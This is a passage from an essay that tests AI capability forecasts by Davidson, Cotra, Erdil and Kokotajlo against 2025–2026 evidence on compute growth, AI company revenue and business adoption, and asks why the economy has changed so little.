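If AI reached 1% in 2025 or later, the two curves give nearly the same answer, because both take about two orders of magnitude to reach 20% and separate only after that. A curve with Davidson's first two orders and ten more above 20% would also give that answer. We can therefore use the record to distinguish four orders from ten only if AI is already well past 20%, and the economic evidence suggests it isn't.

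Another test is Cotra's estimate, from the debate that Habryka moderated, that an AI able to replace a remote OpenAI engineer was about four orders of magnitude beyond GPT-4. If effective compute grew 12-fold a year, it had risen 3.8 orders of magnitude by September 2026. Claude was writing nearly all of Anthropic's code by then, but the growth in Anthropic's headcount suggests that Claude could not replace the company's engineers.

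That makes four orders of magnitude look slightly low, though some of the new employees were surely not engineers. But Cotra may have meant physical compute. If so, her prediction is still far from being tested, because the largest known training run, Grok 4's, used less than two orders of magnitude more physical compute than GPT-4's.

### Why has the economy changed so little?

The simplest explanation for the shortfall is that AI reached 1% later than March 2023. Davidson judged that year that AI could not yet take over 1% of cognitive work, and OpenAI's small revenue in 2024 supports that judgment. If AI reached 1% in early 2026, it could do about 6% of tasks by September on either curve. A delay of about a year between ability and use would then be enough to explain the economic data.

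Slow adoption can't easily explain the whole shortfall. If AI could do 56% of tasks and its total value were ten times Anthropic's revenue, firms would be using AI for only about 2% of the work it could do. Since Davidson counts only tasks that are profitable to automate, nearly every firm would have to be passing up enormous profits.

Adoption is still slow enough to affect estimates of the gap. In the Goldman Sachs survey, most owners who used AI had not built it into their core operations. Financial Express reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention, which tracks spending by existing customers, was about 900%. Customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much, which suggests that firms keep finding work for AI long after they first buy it. But the models improved during that year, so some of the extra spending probably went on tasks that AI could not have done before.

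AI could have considerable ability that doesn't show up in the economy, because automating only part of a job is difficult. In Davidson's imaginary economy of 100 basic tasks, AI that could do 56 of them would have no effect on employment. But if none of those tasks is profitable to automate, Davidson's definition doesn't count them. On his scale, the difficulty of partial automation is therefore a reason to think that AI reached 1% later, not that its abilities are far ahead of its economic effects.

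The measure of effective compute could also be wrong, since tests may overstate algorithmic progress. If only half of that progress, measured in orders of magnitude, carries over to ordinary work, effective compute grows about sevenfold a year instead of 12-fold. Starting from 1% in March 2023, AI would have reached 39% on Davidson's curve and 30% on the even one. Those figures are still far too high, so this error alone can't explain the shortfall.

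Another reason revenue is a poor measure of automation is that Davidson values tasks at 2020 pay. If a translator charged $100 for a document and AI now translates it for a cent, AI has taken over $100 worth of work but added only a cent to revenue. AI could therefore be doing far more work than its revenue suggests. But the savings should raise productivity at the firms that use AI, and nine in ten executives reported no such effect.

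A late start combined with an ordinary delay in adoption seems the most likely explanation. It requires no extreme assumption about how firms behave, and it fits Davidson's view of AI in 2023. It also leaves the size of the gap open, because AI would be on the part of the curve where a gap of four orders of magnitude looks the same as a gap of ten.

### How Erdil's forecasts fared

Erdil's forecasts from November 2023 are useful because some are specific and he was the most cautious of the three forecasters in the debate. In his median scenario, AI might win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, within five years. After ten years, individual AI companies might earn about $30 billion a year, AI would be about as important to the economy as today's technology industry, and training runs would have reached 10²⁸ to 10³⁰ FLOP.

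He was too pessimistic about mathematics. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025, less than two years after the debate. He was even further off on revenue. When he reviewed his forecasts with Barnett in 2025, he moved the date for company revenues of $30 billion to $100 billion forward to 2028 or 2029, but Anthropic earned $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

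In a discussion with Barnett about how much these mistakes should matter, Erdil argues that the one about revenue is more important, because revenue is an objective measure and reflects work people will pay for. He had expected revenue growth to slow as the companies got larger, but it hardly did. His median estimate of the time until AI can do any job a person could do remotely fell from 40 years to about 30.

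In his April 2025 essay for Epoch AI, he gives a median of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated, and about a 30% chance that it happens within ten. He doesn't say there whether he had changed his mind again or meant an easier milestone.

Barnett asks why, if new evidence keeps shortening Erdil's forecasts, he doesn't anticipate the next change and make it now. Erdil replies that he hasn't revised his forecasts often enough to know that he is biased. He also points to AI's slower progress on long-term planning, which he thinks matters more than mathematics in most jobs.

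The results so far fit part of his argument. AI won its olympiad gold medal years early, but most firms still reported no effect on productivity. Anyone who took the medal as a sign that AI could do a large share of ordinary work would have been wrong.

The other two forecasters also have mixed records. Cotra later wrote that AI had improved almost twice as fast as she expected on computer tasks lasting a few hours, and that she had moved her forecast much earlier. Kokotajlo had sketched a scenario in which AI did nearly all the work of AI research by early 2026 and became superintelligent by the third quarter of that year. Those dates were too early. He had offered the scenario as an example to discuss, but he also gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2027.

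In his essay, Erdil gives a second reason for caution, based on how revenue tends to grow. He estimates that work people could do remotely is worth about $20 trillion a year worldwide. If the revenue of the chip company Nvidia kept growing at its long-run exponential rate, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. But since early 2023, Nvidia's annualized revenue had grown by a roughly constant amount each quarter, about $20 billion, and at that pace reaching $20 trillion would take centuries.

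Erdil expects something in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubles. His precedent is the internet industry, whose revenue grew from less than $1 billion in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000, doubling about every year. Since then, it has doubled at most twice, adjusted for inflation.

Anthropic's latest results, covered in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), give this some support. The company's accounts show that quarterly revenue rose by $6.8 billion between the first and second quarters and by $5.4 billion between the second and third. Under steady exponential growth, the second increase would have been much larger than the first. But this is one company over two quarters, and a rival may have won some of its customers. Even the slower rate of 47% a quarter would more than quadruple revenue in a year if it continued.

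Erdil's 20-year figure also reflects the compute needed to *run* AI. He expects AI that automates all remote work to need, at first, at least as much computing power as the brains of the people now doing it. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, spending $10 trillion a year on them two decades from now would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains combined. He thinks this is a reasonable point at which AI's work might become more important to the economy than people's. The calculation doesn't use the training compute gap, so his date could be right whether that gap is four orders of magnitude or ten.
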